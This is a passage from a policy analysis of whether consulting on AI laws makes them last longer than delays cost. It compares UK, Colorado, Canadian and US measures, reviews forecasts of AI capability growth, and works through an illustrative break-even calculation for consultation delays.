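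At the Labour conference soon afterwards, Narayan said that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", partly because British copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the UK. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this was overstated. A developer who trains on unlicensed material may face a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. The argument is also irrelevant to safety, because most frontier models come from the United States and China, and people in Britain can use them wherever they were trained.

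Narayan sounded readier to act on 12 October. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the country needed expert institutions as well as laws. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament the same day, Narayan (2026) raised the possibility of adding AI measures to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. He said ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services.

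That discussion led the government to table an amendment a week later, meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an act) and a consultation with industry will follow. The amendment is much narrower than the law promised in 2024, which would have put duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

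*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten remaining gaps in UK law, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or stop a release. AISI tests models before release because developers let it. The committee pointed out that this guarantees neither access nor action when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety. Narayan's October statement supports this, since he reported that officials had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to keep that access.

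### Consultation as a substitute for legislating

The UK still has no frontier AI statute almost 29 months after the King's Speech, but it did not spend that time on consultation. If the government had opened a 12-week consultation on a draft bill in September 2024, it would have ended before Christmas. The government had a large majority in the Commons, so it could probably have passed a bill if it had been determined to.

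The UK case shows that a promise to consult can replace both the consultation and the law. A minister who says that every option is under consideration can satisfy some of the people who want regulation without giving its opponents a text to attack. This takes little effort and can go on indefinitely. A consultation is more likely to lead to a law when the government publishes a draft, sets a closing date and says when it will decide, which the UK government did not do after its 2024 promise.

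A more charitable explanation is that American policy changed sharply in January 2025, and the government might sensibly have waited to see whether a law would damage its relations with Washington or its access to American models. In that case ministers made a foreign policy judgement that more public comments would not have changed.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave that reason openly on 6 December 2026. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, because Britain might lose access to them. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access if a new regulator were created. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes Reynolds as saying that dealing with the risks was "not as easy" as passing a law.

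The EU's experience is only partial evidence on this question. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the largest American developers still do business there. But the EU has about 450 million people, so leaving it would cost a company far more than leaving the UK. Meta withheld one of its models from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, although its main complaint was about data protection rather than the AI Act. AISI could lose early access to models more easily than the UK could lose commercial access, because developers earn nothing directly from granting early access.

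A consultation on a draft bill could test some of these fears. Officials could ask developers which duties would make them withdraw a model, and compare the answers with what the same companies already do in California and the EU. Developers would have an incentive to exaggerate, but their claims would be public and about a particular text. At present, nobody outside government has seen the bill, and ministers are weighing it against a private threat, or perhaps only their own guess about one.

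## AI laws and rules made with little prior consultation

If consultation makes AI regulation last, measures prepared with little of it should fare worse. A Colorado statute, a Canadian bill and three actions by the US executive branch seem to fit this prediction only partly. None is in force today, but outsiders had more say in some of them than critics suggest, and several ended for reasons that had little to do with how officials prepared them.

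### Colorado's 28-day statute

Colorado's SB 24-205 was the first broad state law on AI in the US. It dealt with algorithmic discrimination, such as a hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants of one race, rather than frontier models. It put duties on the companies that build AI systems for important decisions about people's jobs, housing or health care (developers) and on the companies that use those systems (deployers).

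Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. It spent only five days in the House, which approved it by 41 votes to 22, and passed on 8 May, the last day of the session, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

The bill was rushed, but outsiders had some say. A committee in each chamber considered it, and legislators adopted nine amendments. IAPP's *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill* reports that Rodriguez had worked on the text with a Connecticut senator who was sponsoring a similar bill, and that restrictions on generative AI were dropped before the final vote. AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), a joint letter from trade groups, refers to the amendments they had suggested to legislators. Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential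 modification of SB 24-205* (2025) says that the trade group "repeatedly stressed" problems with the definitions during the session.

Legislators therefore knew who opposed the bill and broadly why, but they left themselves little time to bargain over it. Phil Weiser, the state's attorney general, later said that the bill "would have benefited from a more fulsome process for reflection and feedback", and contrasted it with Colorado's privacy law (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). After technology companies complained of haste, legislators had already used a separate bill to create a task force to review it.

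Passing the law quickly did not make its protections start sooner. The duties were due to start on 1 February 2026, more than 20 months after Polis signed, and the task force met for only about five months. If it had met first, legislators could have passed a revised bill in the spring of 2025 and kept the same start date. It is less certain that they would have passed anything, given what happened when the two sides met.

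### Two attempts at a compromise

The task force had 26 members, including legislators, business representatives, academics and consumer advocates. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025 and heard from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, and from groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. It posted its presentations and meeting summaries online.

*Report and Recommendations* (2025), by the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force, says that task force members agreed on only "a handful of relatively minor" changes to the law. They thought they could settle some other points with more time, such as a clearer list of the decisions the law covers. But they firmly disagreed on whether companies should have a duty of care to prevent discrimination, how much a system must influence a decision before the law applies, which small businesses to exempt, and whether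 companies should get a chance to correct violations before the state acts.

Rodriguez offered a new bill in April 2025, about ten days before the session ended, and technology companies and venture capitalists immediately criticised it (The Gazette, 2025). Weiser asked legislators to delay the law by a year if they could not fix it in time. The bill failed. Legislators also failed to reach an agreement in a special session in August, so they moved the law's start date to 30 June 2026.

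That autumn Polis convened a second group, on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The group published a draft on 17 March 2026, and legislators introduced a nearly identical bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The House approved it 57 to 6 on 9 May, according to PPC Land's *Colorado passes SB 26-189* (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May. The replacement spent even less time in the legislature than the original had, but it followed months of negotiation.

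The second group succeeded where the first had failed, although the chamber's president, Loren Furman, sat on both. One difference was that the second group's meetings were not fully public, according to Woodruff (2026) in *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*. This fits the hypothesis from Switzerland that closed talks are better for reaching compromises, but much else had changed too. The new start date was close, and President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws had singled out Colorado's for criticism.

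The existing law probably helped to produce a deal. Before May 2024, opponents of regulation could win by preventing any agreement. Afterwards, the original law would eventually apply if no agreement was reached, so companies had a reason to accept a milder one. Legislators weakened this pressure when they postponed the start date, since opponents could then hope for another postponement.

### What the negotiations changed

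Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), summaries by two law firms, explain the new law in detail. The main differences are:

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
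| Risk management | Deployers must run a risk programme and assess each system's impact | None required |
| Reports to the attorney general | Companies must report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it | None required |
| Technology covered | High-risk AI systems | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences an important decision, with many exemptions |
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, but simpler |
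| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data, and human review where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Chance to correct violations | No general right | 60 days in most cases, until 2030 |

Business won most of the arguments that had divided the task force. The largest loss for consumers is that nobody has to check for discrimination in advance. Suppose a tool for screening job applicants wrongly marks down people with employment gaps, most of whom are women. The 2024 law would have required the employer to assess the tool for such effects before relying on it. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns that the tool played a part and can ask for a human review, but has no easy way to find out that the tool treats women worse in general.

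Consumer advocates made some gains. The new law covers more kinds of software than the old one, and it voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination. Legislators also tightened the group's draft, which would have given companies up to 90 days to correct violations. Rodriguez called that provision a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Adam Fox, a consumer advocate in the group, testified for the bill and said all sides had made concessions. The campaign group EPIC was more critical. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) objects that the law removes important safety and testing requirements and exempts many of the industries most likely to use such systems.

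Rodriguez blamed the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending to influence AI policy, and the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation. He still sponsored the new bill, but told colleagues he was unhappy with how little it covered. The long negotiation may have shown legislators what was workable, but it also gave the industry two years to organise against a law that had not yet taken effect. Both help to explain the result, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

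Other states also weakened or rejected AI rules at about the same time, so Colorado might have weakened its law even after exemplary consultation. Arnold & Porter describe how Utah narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025, Texas softened its bill before passing it, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill. Connecticut, however, passed a law on AI in employment decisions in 2026.

### How much the lawsuit mattered

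xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case on 24 April. xAI's claims were all constitutional. It argued that the law compelled speech, regulated business outside Colorado, used vague terms and denied equal protection, because it exempted systems meant to increase diversity. The Justice Department concentrated on equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The nearest xAI came to a complaint about preparation was to point out that legislators had enacted the law without formal findings, as Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) notes. A longer process could have produced such findings, though they would not have changed what the law required.

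On 27 April Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted a pause that the parties had jointly requested, and no judge ruled on any of these issues. Attorney General Weiser, who a year earlier had wanted to delay the law, agreed not to enforce it until the court had ruled on xAI's request to block it. An attorney general who believed in the law might have fought the case instead.

The suit can't explain the content of the replacement, because the second group had published its draft more than three weeks before xAI sued. Jung therefore gives the litigation too much credit when describing Colorado as the first success of Trump's task force against state AI laws. The suit probably made the old law harder to defend in the final weeks, and the December order may have influenced the negotiators earlier.

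The compromise did not end the federal opposition either. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even the new version. A deal between Colorado's businesses and consumer groups binds only the people who made it. Similarly, EPA's negotiated gasoline rule did not stop the tank truck companies from suing.

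Colorado has consulted much more carefully on the rules under the new law. Weiser's office took informal suggestions until 13 July, published draft rules on 11 August and held a hearing on 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). It revised the draft before the hearing. The US Chamber of Commerce acknowledged "constructive revisions" in response to earlier comments but still wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

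The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state may not be able to enforce it then. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) also covers any replacement passed in the same session. It appears to give xAI 28 days after the state adopts final rules to ask for an injunction, and it protects companies from enforcement over anything they do up to 14 days after the court decides. If Weiser adopted the rules on 20 December, for example, xAI could wait until 17 January to file, and a decision might take months longer.

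### Canada's AI bill

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for businesses. AIDA would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the government to define those systems later, in regulations.

The government introduced AIDA without first holding a public consultation, and academics and civil society groups heavily criticised it for this. Ministers planned to consult at length on the regulations after the bill passed. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, said in 2023 that the government had held more than 300 meetings about the bill since introducing it. Critics replied that these meetings came after the main choices had been made, and that most were with businesses.

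Champagne then proposed to rewrite much of AIDA. Amendments published in November 2023 listed seven kinds of high-impact use, including hiring and health care, and added duties for general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Some of these changes responded to ChatGPT, which came out after the bill, but a consultation in 2021 could have revealed that people wanted to know which systems the law would cover. The parliamentary committee studying the bill had to do much of that work itself.

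AIDA lapsed with every other unfinished government bill on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. The House of Commons could have voted to revive C-27, the bill that contained AIDA, once it returned. But Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election in March, the day before the House was due to sit.

The government had consulted on privacy reform for years and had introduced an earlier privacy bill in 2020, which an election ended. C-27's privacy provisions still lapsed on the same day as AIDA. The privacy part caused the delay in the committee's final stage of work, and members had not yet reached AIDA. Better consultation on AI would therefore probably not have saved the bill from lapsing in January 2025.

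The lack of consultation may have mattered more afterwards. Trudeau's party won the April 2025 election under Carney, so it could have reintroduced AIDA. Instead, Evan Solomon, the new AI minister, said the government would not bring it back unchanged and wanted lighter regulation. A bill with committed supporters outside government would have been harder to drop. But American policy had turned against AI regulation by then, and Canada depends heavily on trade with the United States, so Solomon might have dropped even a popular bill.

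AIDA spent almost 31 months in Parliament without reaching a final vote, so it never took effect. Skipping the consultation had saved a few months at the start of that period.

### Biden's order on AI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. It also gave federal agencies many tasks with deadlines.

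The White House did not publish a draft of the executive order, but it did more preparation than most orders receive, including seeking outside views. In the spring of 2023, a Commerce Department request for comments on holding AI developers accountable drew more than 1,400 responses. Soon afterwards, the White House's science office asked for views on national priorities for AI, and in July seven leading companies negotiated voluntary safety commitments.

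As he had promised during the campaign, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, together with dozens of Biden's other orders. Because he revoked so many at once, it seems unlikely that the quality of their preparation made any difference.

The order still achieved a good deal in under 15 months. By the end of January 2024 the government was using emergency powers under the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Some of this outlasted the order. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it and changed its emphasis, and California used the order's computing threshold in SB 1047 and SB 53.

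One part of the work shows how consultation can delay a measure until it is too late to take effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and took comments for a month. It had not issued the final rule when Trump took office, so the rule never took effect. A final rule might have lasted a little longer than the order, because the department would have had to repeal it separately. But the comment period was a small part of the delay, as the department had taken more than ten months to propose the rule.

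### The chip diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the "diffusion rule" on exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and countries such as China and Russia remained largely cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

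The department issued it as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public comments. US law exempts export controls from the usual notice and comment, partly because advance warning would let buyers stock up on chips. The department invited comments for 120 days afterwards. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, complained that officials had drafted the rule in secret, and the American chip industry's main association said companies had no meaningful input.

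On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. Companies were due to start complying with most of it two days later, and the comment period was still open. The administration said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended friendly countries in the middle group.

The rule controlled very little in its four months. It may have given the new administration something to offer in talks with countries that wanted chips, but that was not its purpose. Earlier consultation could have shown how angry countries in the middle group were, and perhaps led to a simpler system, but it could not have made the new administration share Biden's view of the problem. A normal comment period would also have pushed the decision past the inauguration, so without a rule issued in January without consultation, there would probably have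 been no rule.

### Withdrawing two Anthropic models

The most abrupt of the five measures came under Trump. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and let them return on 1 July. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But the government had shown that it could take a model off the market, and at its request OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

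The episode lasted 19 days, less than an ordinary 30-day comment period. No legislature or rulemaking agency could have acted so quickly, and if a model posed an immediate danger, speed would matter more than any benefit of consultation. It is less clear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check what standard a model has to meet, or whether officials apply the same one to every company.

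The formal restriction was the shortest-lived of the five measures, but its influence has outlasted it. After what happened in June, a developer has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. This kind of power doesn't need a statute that opponents could repeal, but it depends on the officials who hold it. It could weaken quickly if they lost interest or a court limited their use of export controls.

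### How much the lack of consultation explains

| Measure | Outside input before adoption | Time in effect | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's SB 24-205 | Hearings, amendments and lobbying over 28 days | None | The same sponsor and governor replaced it |
| Canada's AIDA | No public consultation before introduction | None | Trudeau suspended Parliament |
| Biden's AI order | Comments on related questions, but no published draft | 448 days | A new president revoked it |
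| Diffusion rule | No open consultation | 120 days, before most duties began | A new administration rescinded it |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | No public comment period | 19 days | The same administration lifted it |

Two of the five endings resulted from a change of president and a third from a prime minister's resignation. The restriction on Anthropic's models may never have been meant to last. Colorado is therefore the only case in which poor preparation was plausibly a main cause.

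Consultation does not protect an agency's rules from a new president who opposes them. The FCC adopted its net neutrality rules in 2015 after nearly four million comments, and repealed them under Trump. But the repeal also had to go through notice and comment, so the old rules stayed in force until June 2018, almost 17 months into his first term. By contrast, Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on the first day of his second term. The net neutrality rules lasted longer because of the procedure for repealing a rule, which would have applied regardless of how many people had commented on the original.

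Lack of time can also explain both why a rule skipped consultation and why it ended early. Biden's officials issued the diffusion rule in their last week because they were about to lose power, so they had no time to consult on it first and could not defend it afterwards. In a comparison of consulted and unconsulted measures, the rule's early end would seem to result from the lack of consultation rather than the timing.

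These cases are also well known partly because they failed. New York's and Illinois's frontier AI statutes apparently had no special consultation either, and both are still law, although neither has taken effect. Including them makes the group's record look less bad.

The closest match for Colorado's law is the high-risk part of the EU AI Act, which also covers uses such as hiring. The EU spent six years on its law and Colorado's legislature spent 28 days, yet both postponed the duties they had placed on companies before those duties took effect. The EU kept most of them for a later date, while Colorado deleted them. Longer preparation may have helped the EU's version survive, since more governments and parties had committed to it. But an EU law is also harder to amend than a state statute, and no higher government was threatening to strike the Act down.

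## What delay costs when AI capabilities change quickly

If a law on factory emissions is delayed by a year, people lose roughly a year of cleaner air, because the factories will be much the same when the law starts. A year's delay to a frontier AI statute could do more harm, because the models it covers may be far more capable by then. Whether it does depends mainly on how fast AI is improving and how much governments can learn while they wait.

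### The pace of progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best score was 122 in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and is now 174, according to the website Globaia.

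Index points are easier to interpret when compared with the gaps between models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and its later GPT-6 Astra scored 166. If the trend continues, the record will rise by 3.5 points during a three-month consultation, which is nearly the gap between those two models, and by 14 points during a 12-month consultation. The 14-point rise is larger than the gap of about 10 points between o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and o3, which OpenAI released seven months later.

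METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do, counted in the hours a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. To estimate this, METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time the people took. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work alone. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

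At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

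Progress may also be speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic's pace rose from about 15 points a year to about 29.

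| Measure | Recent pace | Change during 3 months | Change during 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best model | 14 points a year | 3.5 points | 14 points |
| Anthropic's version of the index, its own models | About 29 points a year | About 7 points | About 29 points |
| METR's task length | Doubles every 3.6 months | 1.8 times as long (40 hours becomes about 71) | 10 times as long (40 hours becomes about 400) |

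The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A 10% error in the doubling time would change the tenfold growth in a year to between eightfold and thirteenfold.

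However, some tenfold increases in the length of tasks AI models can complete are harder to achieve than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The step from one week to ten weeks may therefore not resemble earlier tenfold increases.

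Models also do worse on real work than on test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. According to Faisal, the real lengths were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In METR's update, no model designed an evaluation good enough for METR to use, although the best attempt was much closer than any a year earlier.

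This gap probably matters less for frontier AI statutes than for laws on AI in the workplace. Models do best on tasks whose results a computer can check, and some of the dangers these statutes cover involve such tasks. A computer can check, for example, whether a cyberattack got into a network. The measures that show faster progress are therefore a reasonable guide to how much a catastrophic-risk law could miss during a delay, while the slower ones suit a law about hiring tools.

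### When AI might replace the best researchers

A month of delay would matter more if AI took over the work of improving AI, since progress could then accelerate further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

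METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason for this forecast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Depending on the method, they estimated that the AI researcher would arrive between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

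The forecasters have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Since then, they have mostly moved their forecast dates earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

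*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change on 16 August. If a government had opened a 12-week consultation that day, it would have closed two days before the sharp revision on 10 November, and the comments would have been based on the older forecasts.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep speeding up its own development with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this soon.

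These milestones differ somewhat, since an AI could replace AI researchers well before it could do every job. But legislators may have only a year to act before AI research is automated if the AI Futures Project is right, and probably much longer if Erdil is.

### Acting early or waiting to learn

David Collingridge described the basic problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can still change its course fairly easily, but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Since a government can act too early or too late, Collingridge favoured decisions that are easy to correct.

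Gary Marchant, a law professor, described a related "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011). Technology keeps changing, but legislators write many laws as if it will stay the same. The legislatures, agencies and courts that should update those laws have also become slower. On this view, a long consultation widens the gap. But a law that requires companies to follow their own published safety framework may go out of date more slowly than one with a fixed technical threshold.

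Waiting can still be worthwhile if it reveals whether a law is a good idea. In an invented example, a legislature is considering a duty that is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 6 units of harm each month for the next 24 months, and it will know which after six months.

- If it passes the law now and cannot undo it, the expected benefit is 2 units a month, or 48 in total.
- If it waits six months and passes the law only if it is good, the expected benefit is 90 units (half of 10 × 18).
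- If it passes the law now and can repeal it after six months, the expected benefit is 102 units (12 from the first six months and 90 from the rest).

Waiting to pass a law is better than acting now only if mistakes in it would be hard to undo. Legislatures amend many laws within two or three years but repeal major ones less often, so most AI laws can probably be undone, though not as easily as a law that can be repealed after six months.

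The example also assumes that the legislature learns just as much without a law. This is doubtful for frontier AI, because developers hold much of the relevant information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR had unusually good access, but the public still can't check much of its reasoning. A consultation might persuade developers to reveal a little more, but a statute could require them to report this evidence. The need to wait for information is therefore a weaker argument against a disclosure law than against a law that restricts what companies can build.

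In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (2007), law professors Jacob Gersen and Eric Posner examined rules that control when legislatures can act. A compulsory delay can help when legislators might otherwise act rashly or in their own interest, but it also postpones the benefits of good laws. By the same reasoning, delay probably does the most harm when the people a law would regulate gain from every month without it. Frontier developers are often in that position, although some have supported regulation.

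*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how fast society should adopt a new technology that raises productivity but might turn out to cause a disaster. Businesses that have adopted the technology may not be able to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best path in the model is to adopt the technology gradually at first and faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

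The argument for waiting therefore applies to deploying AI as well as to regulating it. If a government delays regulation while companies keep releasing AI systems, it may be choosing the riskier kind of delay. But the model leaves out badly written laws, which consultation is mainly supposed to prevent, so it supports caution about AI more clearly than it supports any particular statute.

### A break-even calculation

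A simple calculation can compare the time consultation costs with the protection it might give. It is invented for illustration and does not come from any published study. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the law passes.
- b is its benefit in each month that it applies unchanged.
- λ is the monthly hazard of amendment.
- d is the delay in months that consultation causes.
- T is the number of months, counted from now, in which the law can matter.

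If the law passes, it starts in month d. With a constant hazard, the chance that it is still unchanged in a later month t is e^(−λ(t − d)). Adding up these chances over the remaining T − d months gives the number of unchanged months to expect. The law's value is therefore:

V = p × b × (1 − e^(−λ(T − d))) / λ

Suppose a law made without consultation has no delay and a hazard of 1.5% a month, while a consulted law has a hazard of 0.975%. This 35% reduction matches Brenner and Fazekas's estimate for impact assessments.

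Suppose T is 24 months. Without consultation, a law that passes would stay unchanged for an expected 20.2 months. A 12-month consultation leaves 12 months, and the law would stay unchanged for an expected 11.3 of them. To be worth the delay, the consultation would have to raise the chance of passing by a factor of about 1.8 (20.2 divided by 11.3), for example from 40% to 71%. If the bill already had a better than 56% chance, the consultation could not make up for the delay, because the required chance would exceed 100%.

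The next table gives the factor for other periods. When the factor is below 1, consultation is worthwhile even if it makes the law slightly less likely to pass.

| Months in which the law can matter | Factor needed with a 3-month delay | Factor needed with a 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.27 | Impossible, because no time is left |
| 24 | 1.06 | 1.78 |
| 36 | 0.99 | 1.30 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
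| 120 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

If consultation does not affect the chance of passing, a 12-month delay is worthwhile only when T is more than about 66 months, and a three-month delay only when T is more than about 33 months. Durability has little time to help over shorter periods. Even a consultation that made amendment impossible would need about 44 months to make up for a 12-month delay.

No study measures how much consultation changes p. California's second bill passed a year after the first was vetoed, but it was weaker, so b probably fell as p rose.

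The important delay is to the law's starting date, which can differ greatly from the time allowed for comments. For example, Swiss laws that went through consultation took 26 months longer, while California's comment period probably delayed SB 53 very little.

T depends on what a law is for. If its purpose is to make developers adopt safety practices before AI research is automated, the AI Futures Project's forecast implies a T of perhaps 12 to 18 months. A year-long consultation would take up most or all of that time. If the law would still be useful afterwards, for example by making companies report incidents, T could be much longer even if the early forecast is right. With Erdil's median date of 2040, T would be more than 150 months, and either consultation would be worth the delay.

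### How much depends on the assumptions

The hazard ratio is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from impact assessments and may not reflect cause and effect. Across its 95% interval, about 0.48 to 0.87, the break-even for a three-month delay runs from 28 to 51 months, and for a 12-month delay from 57 months to almost eight years. If consultation does not lower the hazard, delay can be worthwhile only if it makes the law better or more likely to pass. The calculation also rests on the untested assumption that a three-month consultation protects a law as much as a 12-month one.

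Under the formula, a law's first amendment ends all its benefits, which overstates the importance of durability. Most amendments leave much of a law in place, and some improve it. If the first amendment removed half of the monthly benefit, the break-even point would rise from 33 to 53 months for the shorter delay and from 66 to about 125 months for the longer one. If it removed only a quarter, the 12-month delay would never be worthwhile, however long the law mattered.

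A stronger argument for consultation is that a hasty law may do harm. Suppose a quarter of hurried laws do as much harm each month as a good law does good, and consultation lowers this share to a tenth. The average monthly benefit would rise from 0.5b to 0.8b, a factor of 1.6. When T is 24 months, that would easily justify a three-month delay but still not a 12-month one. How often consultation prevents a harmful law is unknown. Consultation can miss serious problems, as it did in the EU, which failed to plan for technical standards arriving late.

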